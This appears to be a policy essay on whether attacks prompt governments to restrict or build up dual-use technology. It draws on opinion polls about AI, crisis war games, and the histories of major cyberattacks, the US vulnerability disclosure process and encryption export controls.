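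Average support for surveillance did not differ significantly between the three groups. Support rose by about 0.4 points for each extra point of perceived threat to the nation, also measured on a six-point scale. But the researchers assigned people to an attack, not to a level of perceived threat, so this link may only mean that people who worry about national security also favor surveillance. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. Israelis have also lived through many real attacks, so they may have learned little from ninety seconds of virtual reality.

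The method of attack may affect how strongly people want to retaliate. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to respond with force to a cyberattack than to other attacks that did the same damage. Still, *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Shandler, Dor and Canetti, 2022) linked cyberattacks to demands for military intervention, support for curbing civil liberties and lower trust in government. *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer, 2023) points out that calling an attack terrorism makes it easier for governments to use heavy-handed powers.

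People who fear AI can also support its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose these uses, but such people were more likely to support them. Perhaps they wanted their own side to have a dangerous technology before others did, as a security dilemma would predict. The survey cannot confirm this, because it measured both attitudes at once. A person can also want strict safety rules for companies and powerful AI for the army.

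### American opinion during the AI incidents of 2026

American polls show strong support for restricting AI, and worry about misuse does not seem to weaken it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. This suggests that concern about misuse has not distracted people from the companies.

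In June the AI Policy Institute, which studies and polls on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But when the only alternative was no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. None of the pairs included building stronger AI faster for defence, so the poll does not show whether voters would prefer restriction to that option, its most serious competitor, after an attack.

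Polls that mention China come closer to this choice. In April, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The parties differ more on the race itself. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans supported export controls, compared with 61% of Democrats. Export controls are a restriction, but they are also a way to win a race by slowing the other side.

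Polls show no clear change in American opinion after the AI incidents of summer 2026. In May, more than 70% of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly (Axios, *An AI hate wave is here*, 2026). In October, 64% said in another poll that it was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so they are not good evidence that concern fell, but they give no sign that it surged either. Quinnipiac also found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Opinion may already have been too negative to worsen much.

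An incident could still matter by giving campaigners a better argument. Engagious (2026) tested political messages about AI in two rounds for *AI message testing August 2026*. The first round cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, became public, and Engagious rewrote its script. But people in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so more fear might not add many supporters.

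Public support for slowing AI development has not determined government policy. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. In the October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. After an attack, the president's view of China could affect policy more than public opinion does, as the White House's view of Iraq did in 2002.

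### Crisis games

Researchers can seldom watch officials make such decisions, but they can invite officials and experts to simulate them. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a war game in which 580 players, divided into teams, led a country through a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to hacking, and some had a secret way to hack the rival's system. The researchers varied these two conditions to compare how teams handled the same crisis.

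Teams that were overconfident about their own hacking tools planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear of being hacked did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable teams were more inclined to let commanders launch without further approval or to automate part of the decision. They wanted to protect their ability to retaliate, but these choices could make an accidental launch more likely. The result only partly supports Jervis's idea that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma, since confidence in a new weapon was more dangerous than fear.

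Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about AI in which players lead governments and AI companies as the technology advances over several years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games held over four years. Races were common and destabilising. Players also negotiated international agreements to contain the risks, but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was important throughout, and an unexpected crisis could sharply change the course of a game. These findings are consistent both with incidents speeding up races and with incidents slowing them. The evidence is also weaker than in the nuclear game, because it rests on what the organisers noticed and they did not compare otherwise identical games with and without an attack.

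The research organisation RAND has run a game, "Robot Insurgency", that is closer to a misuse incident. Players take the roles of senior American officials during a destructive AI-enabled cyberattack whose source is unclear. They have to consider whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own caused it. The answer affects whom they could punish and whether they should treat China as an enemy or ask for its help. In a real crisis, officials might have to choose between restriction and build-up before they knew whether the cause was misuse or an accident.

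Players in a game don't have to face voters, pay for what they order or live with the result. A game also ends after a few hours or days, so it cannot show whether a legislature would fund a programme or a company would obey a new rule two years later. The designers decide which options work, so if their rules reward the first team to build powerful AI, they have partly caused any race in the game. Differences between teams that play under the same rules are more informative. Researchers could test the question directly by describing the same damage to every team, blaming it on a rival's attack in half the games and on an accident in the rest, and comparing the budgets and restrictions that the players approve.

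## What states did after major cyber attacks

Governments have been making choices of this kind after cyber attacks since 1988, and cyber technology is about as dual-use as any.

### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It was supposed to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they stopped working. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), it brought 10% of the early internet to a halt in under 24 hours. Estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. Morris broke into other people's computers on purpose but did not mean to disable them, so the worm was closer to an accident than to a misuse incident.

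The response to the Morris worm was almost entirely protective. Within weeks, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to collect reports of flaws and warn people about them. A court convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, under a 1986 law against computer fraud and sentenced him to probation, community service and a $10,050 fine. Nobody restricted research on self-copying programs, and there was no foreign enemy to arm against. The internet was growing so fast that somebody would probably have founded a response team within a few years anyway.

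### The 2008 intrusion and US Cyber Command

In 2008 a worm got into the US military's classified networks, apparently after somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, later blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever. The Pentagon banned flash drives that November and partly lifted the ban fifteen months later.

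In June 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which both defends military networks and attacks other countries' networks. Craig and Valeriano (2016), in *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, report that the command's budget rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, while total military spending fell. By its tenth year it had seven component commands and 133 teams, according to *Ten Years In*, a book about the command. Of those teams, 68 protected networks, and most of the others carried out or supported operations against foreign targets.

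The United States would probably have created something like Cyber Command even without the intrusion. Its military had run joint units for attacking and defending networks for about ten years, and the new command brought them together. The intrusion gave Gates a good reason to do this quickly.

### Stuxnet and Iran's cyber programme

In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had destroyed 984 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, about a fifth of those there. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it.

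Iran could not restrict a technology that its enemies controlled, so it built up its own cyber capabilities. In March 2012 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace. That August, Iranian hackers deleted data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. They also flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. The Americans became alarmed in turn. In January 2013 General William Shelton, the head of Air Force Space Command, said that the cyber attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear site had "generated a reaction" and announced plans to add 1,000 cyber staff to his command. US Cyber Command's budget more than doubled the following year.

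The Iranian and American build-ups after Stuxnet closely resemble Jervis's security dilemma, except that they began with an attack. But Iran also had other reasons to build up. Iranian hackers had defaced Twitter in 2009, before Stuxnet was discovered, and the government wanted more control over the internet after that year's mass protests. Craig and Valeriano found that Iran's cyber security budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015, but they had no earlier figures to tell whether spending jumped after Stuxnet. They also accept that Russia and China may have influenced American spending more than Iran did.

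Stuxnet also spread some of the capability. It infected computers far outside Natanz, researchers published detailed analyses of it, and criminals reused one of its exploits for years.

### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

The attacks of 2017 are the clearest example of a defensive build-up that made later attacks worse. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over an unpatched machine across a network without anyone clicking on anything. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

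In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. The agency then reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May, only four weeks later. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. It would have done more damage if a British researcher had not found a way to switch it off on the day it appeared. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

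On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread beyond Ukraine to companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

WannaCry depended on the NSA's tool, EternalBlue, to spread. NotPetya used it too, but could also infect patched computers using stolen passwords, so it would have done serious damage without EternalBlue. The patch was available before either attack, but many organisations take months or years to install patches. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, far fewer computers would still have been vulnerable in 2017.

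The NSA had the exploit to itself for years, but North Korea was using it within a month of its publication. North Korea's programmers did not have to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it.

Most of the immediate response to WannaCry was protective. Microsoft issued a patch even for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting in 2014, and the British government promised £150 million for cyber security in the health service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called for governments to be required to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile them. Five days after the attack, American senators introduced a bill to write into law the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws, but Congress did not pass it.

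### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

That procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which covers *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, from the newsletter Zero Day, describes how it works. An agency that discovers a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one working day to tell the other agencies, which then have five to say how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command, which use such flaws, as well as departments more concerned with fixing them.

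If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven working days to report the flaw. Otherwise the board reviews the decision every year, or within a day if it learns that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting the flaw.

The government wrote the first version of these rules in a 2010 charter. It kept the existence of the process secret until 2014 and released the charter only in 2016, in response to a lawsuit. Agencies did not follow the rules for the first few years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Barack Obama on cyber security, told Zero Day that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in that period, under an internal procedure. If the agency had EternalBlue by 2012, as the reports of five years' use imply, it probably first decided to keep the flaw without input from any other department.

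On 15 November 2017 the White House published a new charter for deciding whether to use or disclose security flaws. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described it as an answer to demands for transparency that had grown after the Shadow Brokers leak. The charter named the agencies that take part, listed the factors they weigh, and put the National Security Council in charge. The previous charter had emphasised the government's interests, but the new one put the public's security first unless there was a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted the government's claim that it had already "given up some really exquisite capabilities".

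The new rules left large gaps. Agencies do not have to submit flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement, or some of the flaws they get from foreign governments. Apart from a later requirement to report to Congress, the process is policy rather than law, so a president can change it.

The government has long claimed that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gave the first public figures. It reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 had been considered in earlier years. The government did not publish how many flaws it kept, and it does not know how many of the 39 were patched. If the 90% figure held for new submissions, it kept about three of them that year. But that estimate leaves out the purchased flaws, and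 a single flaw like the one behind EternalBlue can matter more than dozens of others.

A serious argument for keeping software flaws secret is that rivals seldom find the same ones. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report, examined about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover roughly 6% of such flaws each year. On that estimate, an intelligence agency that discloses a flaw usually loses a useful tool without taking one away from its enemies. But somebody can also steal the exploits, as happened with those the Shadow Brokers released, and one theft can expose the whole collection.

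The board also has trouble estimating what a stolen exploit could do. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft can't always work out how many medical devices, banking machines and other systems contain a vulnerable piece of its code.

### Why offensive operations grew in 2018

Less than a year after publishing the charter, the same administration made it easier for the military to attack foreign networks. In May 2018, Cyber Command became one of the military's top-level commands. In August, President Trump replaced Obama-era rules that required several departments, and often the White House, to approve most significant cyber operations. In September, the Pentagon adopted a strategy of "defending forward", which meant disrupting attackers on their own or other foreign networks before they reached American ones. That November, Cyber Command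 cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election. The Heritage Foundation's *2022 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2021) presents this operation as a way to prevent interference.

The charter did little to limit government hacking. It covers which flaws the government may keep secret, not how often it may attack or whom. Hackers also don't need many zero-days, since they can often get in through stolen passwords or old, unpatched flaws. Rob Joyce made this point in 2016 as head of the NSA's hacking unit, and later ran the disclosure process at the White House.

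Officials had also concluded from the attacks of 2016 and 2017 that Russia, North Korea and others kept attacking because the consequences were too mild, and that better defences would not change this. *Keep Dreaming*, by Burgers and Robinson, describes a growing belief among states that offensive tactics are the best form of cyber defence. A state that believes this will see an attack as a reason to build more offensive tools, even if the attackers used a tool stolen from that state.

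WannaCry and NotPetya did not slow the expansion, though they were not its main cause either. In December 2016, before either attack, Congress had told the Pentagon to raise Cyber Command's status, and Russian interference in that year's election strongly influenced the new strategy. The United States became somewhat more careful about which software flaws it kept secret, but much freer in how it used them.

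### SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

Defending forward did not prevent the next large intrusion. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service slipped malicious code into updates of Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then spied on nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. On 7 May 2021, a criminal ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a system that carried nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel. Drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid a ransom of $4.4 million, about half of which the FBI recovered.

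On 12 May 2021, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that his staff had been drafting since the SolarWinds attack. It gave federal agencies 180 days to encrypt their data and require a second proof of identity at login, and it started work on security standards for companies that sell software to the government. Later that month the government ordered pipeline operators to report attacks within 12 hours. Congress had already given the federal cyber security agency an extra $650 million in March, and its yearly budget rose from about $2 billion in 2021 to $2.9 billion in 2023.

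Nearly all of the US response was protective. Cyber Command helped hunt for the intruders after SolarWinds and, as the Heritage Foundation noted, was to give policymakers options for penalizing them. It later acted against ransomware gangs, and the Pentagon planned to add 14 cyber teams to its 133, although neither SolarWinds nor ransomware alone explains that decision. The government placed no new limits on intrusion tools. It could hardly have called for a ban on the kind of spying Russia did on SolarWinds' customers, because American agencies also spy on foreign networks.

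Some of the measures did not last. The order also created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the board that investigates plane crashes, to investigate major attacks. The Trump administration dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025.

### Whether attacked states build cyber forces

These cases are all famous, and four of the five concern the United States. Counts of military cyber units give a broader picture. Seven countries had such a unit in 2000, ten in 2007, and 61 by 2018, more than a third of all countries with active armed forces. The count covers only active-duty military organisations with authority over cyber operations, so it leaves out reserve units, teams that only repair networks, and civilian agencies such as the NSA. By 2018 nearly 80% of NATO members had a cyber force, compared with about a quarter of other countries. Many NATO members may have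 copied their allies rather than reacted to attacks on themselves. The figures also don't measure how large or skilled the units were.

Craig and Valeriano looked for arms races between the United States and Iran and between North and South Korea. They asked whether both sides were building up unusually fast and whether each was reacting to the other. The sequence is fairly clear in the Korean case. After attacks on government and bank websites in 2009, South Korea created a cyber command of about 200 people and cited the North as the reason. In 2012 it called for 1,000, and after another attack in 2013 it announced plans to train 5,000 more.

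The evidence on the size of these build-ups is weaker. The reported twelvefold rise in the number of North Korean hackers since 2009 comes from defectors and South Korean news organisations. The main measure for South Korea is the number of web servers that encrypt transactions, which probably reflects online shopping more than fear of the North. The researchers concluded that both pairs were in arms races, but acknowledged they could not prove that either side's actions caused the other's build-up.

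Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, then tested the idea on 194 countries from 2000 to 2017. The table shows the share of yearly observations in which a country had a military cyber unit, and whether each link held up in four statistical models that controlled for wealth, technical skill, democracy and time.

| Condition | Had a unit when it was absent | Had a unit when it was present | Significant after controls |
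|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rival state | 6% | 15% | In all four models |
| A rival with a cyber unit | 6% | 32% | In none |
| Rivalry with the United States | 8% | 31% | In none |
| Cyber attacks in the previous three years | 10% | 57% | In two of the four |

Having more rivals predicted a cyber unit in every model. In one of them, a typical increase in the number of rivals raised the probability of having a unit from 12% to 28%. Being attacked appeared to matter most at first, but its link to having a unit was no longer statistically significant in the two models that controlled for programming skill, which Craig measured by results in international mathematics and computing contests for school students. Countries with many good programmers may be both attractive targets and able to staff a cyber unit.

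Craig concludes that the security dilemma has limited relevance here, since countries did not seem to react to their rivals' cyber units. This fits poorly with the arms races he and Valeriano had described four years earlier between two pairs of countries. Those pairs are among the most hostile in the world, so they may be exceptions.

Attacks may still have an effect, however. In one pair of models, an average of one more attack a year multiplied the odds of having a unit by about 4.3 without the control for programming skill, and by about 3.1 with it. The second estimate is still large but less certain, partly because it rests on about a quarter fewer observations.

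A harder problem is that rivalry may cause both the attacks and the cyber units. Two hostile countries would probably hack each other, and they would probably build cyber units even if neither had yet hacked the other. The data can't separate this explanation well from the possibility that attacks lead countries to build units, because they include only attacks between rival states. A country without a rival could not count as attacked, and criminal attacks like the one on Colonial Pipeline would not count. The models also relate recent attacks to whether a country has a unit, not when it founded one, so an attack on a country that had set up its unit years earlier still strengthens the measured link between attacks and units.

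Cyber build-ups may also cause attacks. Craig also found that cyber capabilities were associated with more cyber attacks between rivals. If countries use their new cyber units, the resulting attacks could justify further build-ups.

Attacks had a similarly uncertain link to civilian response teams like the one founded after the Morris worm. Countries with recent attacks had such a team in 91% of observations, compared with 39% for other countries, but the link was again significant in only two of four models. Rivalry predicted these teams less reliably than it predicted military units, which suggests that countries build offensive forces because they fear particular rivals, but build response teams for more general reasons.

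### Criminal law, UN norms and security duties

Governments have also tried to restrain cyber attacks, mostly by restricting what people may do with the technology. The Budapest Convention of 2001, which about 80 countries have joined, requires members to outlaw breaking into computers and making or selling hacking tools for criminal use. It does not cover tools for authorised testing. Such laws work reasonably well against criminals the police can reach. The United States charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018 and six Russian officers over NotPetya in 2020, but their governments have not handed them over.

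In 2015 a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. One is that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. The General Assembly endorsed the norms that December, the same month Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Further talks collapsed in June 2017, the month of the NotPetya attack, but all UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

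Narrower agreements may do better. In September 2015, under threat of US sanctions, China agreed with the United States that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun the year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement limited one use of hacking and let both countries keep their tools and hackers. Burgers and Robinson argue that arms control for cyber weapons is not viable. Exploits are harder for inspectors to count than missiles because a government can copy an exploit in seconds and hide it on a flash drive.

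Security duties for companies have lasted longer than many other measures. The European Union first imposed them on operators of essential services in 2016, before WannaCry. It extended them in 2022, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When operators patch their systems, existing exploits become less useful to everyone. These rules limit the damage attackers can do, but they do not restrict who may develop or hold the tools.

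The disclosure process comes closer to limiting the capability itself, because the NSA's own hackers gradually lose the use of each disclosed flaw as users install the patch. How much it limits the capability depends on the president. Jason Healey, a former government cyber security strategist, told Zero Day that the Trump administration could reverse the default and keep flaws unless there was a reason to disclose them. Healey and Michael Daniel have since argued, in *After the Flood* (2026), that the process needs to change because AI is about to uncover a great many new flaws.

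## Export controls on encryption and hacking tools

For about fifty years, the US government restricted the export of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. American law treated encryption as a munition. The controls date from the early Cold War, and their main purpose was to help American spies read foreign messages. No attack caused them, although officials later cited terrorism in their favour. The case is therefore better evidence about how long a restriction lasts than about what governments do after an attack. Still, several attacks took place while officials were arguing over the controls, and those attacks made little difference.

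Encryption is mostly a defence, though it can hide a terrorist's plans from the police as well as a company's secrets from thieves. The government limited this defence to keep an advantage in spying.

### How the controls worked

Until 1983, a company needed a separate State Department licence for every export of encryption, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The department could take as long as it liked and refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which controlled dual-use goods, had to decide within 120 days and give specific reasons for a refusal. Software companies therefore wanted the government to move their products from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. In 1992 the government agreed to move mass-market programs with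 keys of no more than 40 bits.

An encryption key is a number, and each extra bit doubles how many keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every value in 15 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try them all.

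The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders suspected that the government approved only what the NSA could easily break.

Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength, but export controls weakened what they used. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in American shops and offered a 40-bit version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version too because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though many would not bother.

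### From the Clipper chip to the 2000 rule

In April 1993 the U.S. government tried to make strong encryption available while keeping its ability to wiretap calls. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) announced the Clipper chip, which NSA engineers had designed for telephones. The chip encrypted each call with a new key and sent an encrypted copy of that key with the call. Two agencies would each hold half of the number needed to decrypt the copy. Police with a court order could record a call, read the chip's serial number, collect both halves and decrypt the conversation. President Bill Clinton's staff said encryption could help "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals". They cited no particular attack, although terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center seven weeks earlier.

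Manufacturers did not have to use the Clipper chip, and few wanted to. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could tamper with the chip's locked copy of the encryption key so that the police could not use it, while the encryption still worked. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written to oppose new limits on encryption, calls this the final blow to the chip. The government spent several more years promoting similar schemes in which a third party held the keys.

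By then strong encryption was already available for free. In June 1991 somebody had posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Zimmermann later said he had released it for free because of a Senate bill that year urging companies to give the government access to encrypted messages. The proposed restriction had thus sped up the technology's spread. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegal export for about three years. They dropped the case in January 1996 and refused to say why, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

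Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and was told he would need a licence, as if he were exporting arms. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled for him three times. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one that requiring a licence to publish source code, the form of a program that people write and read, violated the right to free speech. The judges noted that the rules did not cover the same code printed on paper. Supporters of PGP, another encryption program, had already published its code as a book for this reason.

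In 1996, while both cases were making news, a National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government relax the export controls gradually without abolishing them. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances and could see the secret evidence.

In November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) prepared to move most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but removed some of the advantages of being on it. The department no longer had to consider whether foreigners could already buy a similar encryption product elsewhere, as it normally did for other products, and the Justice Department gained a vote on encryption licences. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they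 promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At the end of that year the government allowed exports of 56-bit products to almost every country without requiring any promise about keys. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records that the government also allowed exports of products with keys of 128 bits or more for banks, health organisations and online merchants in selected countries. A full search for a 128-bit key would have taken the foundation's machine billions of times the age of the universe.

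The last large step came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers and widely available retail products to foreign governments. Most products still needed a technical review first, other sales to governments needed a licence, and bans on trade with countries such as Iran and North Korea stayed in place. Anyone could publish free source code online after notifying the bureau.

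### Why the government gave way

American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and by the mid-1990s experts were predicting billions of dollars in losses from the controls. By 1999 more than half the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of them. Vice President Al Gore, who announced some of the relaxations, was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the 2000 rule as the end of a long tug of war and reports that the industry saw it as a victory.

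The companies also argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere, but the evidence for this was weaker than they claimed. One survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but these included American ones, and the National Research Council found serious mistakes in many of the foreign products it examined. One British program accepted a single-character password. A government study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The council's committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption to some extent, but it could not tell how much because few Americans used encryption either.

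Foreign competition was a more serious threat by 2000, when European governments were considering letting encryption move freely between them. The Bureau of Export Administration promised to respond so that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. Knowledge had always been harder to contain than products, and Zimmermann could write most of PGP by himself. A frontier AI model needs thousands of scarce chips, so foreign supply may weaken the June 2026 American export controls on AI models more slowly than it weakened the controls on encryption.

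*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) gives more credit to the courts, arguing that the government eased its rules whenever a judge seemed about to strike them down. The dates fit this fairly well. The White House announced its new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after losing the appeal. Two weeks later the court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The new rule exempted most published source code, and the larger panel never heard the case. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) recounts that a government lawyer told the court in 2002 that officials would not enforce several of the remaining rules. The judge dismissed the suit in 2003. But the appeals court had ruled only on source code, so its decision explains the exemption for programmers much better than it explains why Microsoft could sell strong encryption to foreign banks.

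The defensive value of encryption helped persuade the security agencies. They had accepted strong encryption for banks years earlier because they wanted a safe financial system, and by the late 1990s hospitals, shops and military contractors needed the same protection. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said in 1999 that the national security establishment strongly supported the new policy and had written its first draft, as the journalist Rachel Chalmers reported. Hamre may have been presenting a defeat as a choice. On the same day, the White House proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help police deal with encrypted evidence, so officials were already planning other ways to read it.

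Commerce probably mattered most, since companies pressed for looser controls throughout, and the controls were loosened for their customers in turn, first banks, then online merchants, and finally everyone. The controls lasted for decades while hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, but less than ten years once the internet gave ordinary businesses a use for it.

### The flaws that export limits left behind

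Some of the damage lasted much longer. In the 1990s, programmers had built "export-grade" modes into the software that protects websites, so that American servers with strong encryption could still connect to foreign browsers with weak encryption. These modes limited message keys to 40 bits and the public keys used to agree on them to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than message keys to be equally secure. After 2000 nobody needed these modes, but many servers still had them switched on.

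In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack on the old export-grade modes. An attacker who controlled a victim's network connection could intercept the browser's opening message and ask the server for an export-grade key instead of a strong one. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then work out the matching private key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key for days or weeks, so the attacker could reuse the result. More than a third of the secure websites that the researchers scanned still offered export-grade keys, including the NSA's public website.

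Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the shared rules that browsers and servers follow, rather than a bug in the browser. It attacked a different method of agreeing on keys, in which both computers do calculations with a large prime number. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of calculation on that prime, the team could break individual connections in around a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first.

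Browser makers fixed both flaws quickly, and the researchers knew of no criminals who had used them. But the restriction, which was meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, was still making Americans' connections easier to attack fifteen years after the government dropped it. Advocates of safeguards that deliberately weaken a product would have to explain how they would later remove every weakened copy.

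### Attacks and the demand for access

The history of these export controls offers little evidence that attacks lead to tighter rules. In August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Less than six weeks later, Vice President Al Gore announced looser export rules for encryption.

September 11 was a much stronger test. Two days after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a worldwide rule that encryption products must give governments a way in. By the middle of October he had dropped the idea. The Patriot Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, made it easier to tap telephones and obtain records but did not limit encryption. Diffie and Landau summed up the result in the title of a paper, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. Investigators had found no sign that the hijackers relied on encryption, so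 the attacks supported Gregg's case less than they might have. He was also asking Congress to reopen an argument that the software industry had won only twenty months before.

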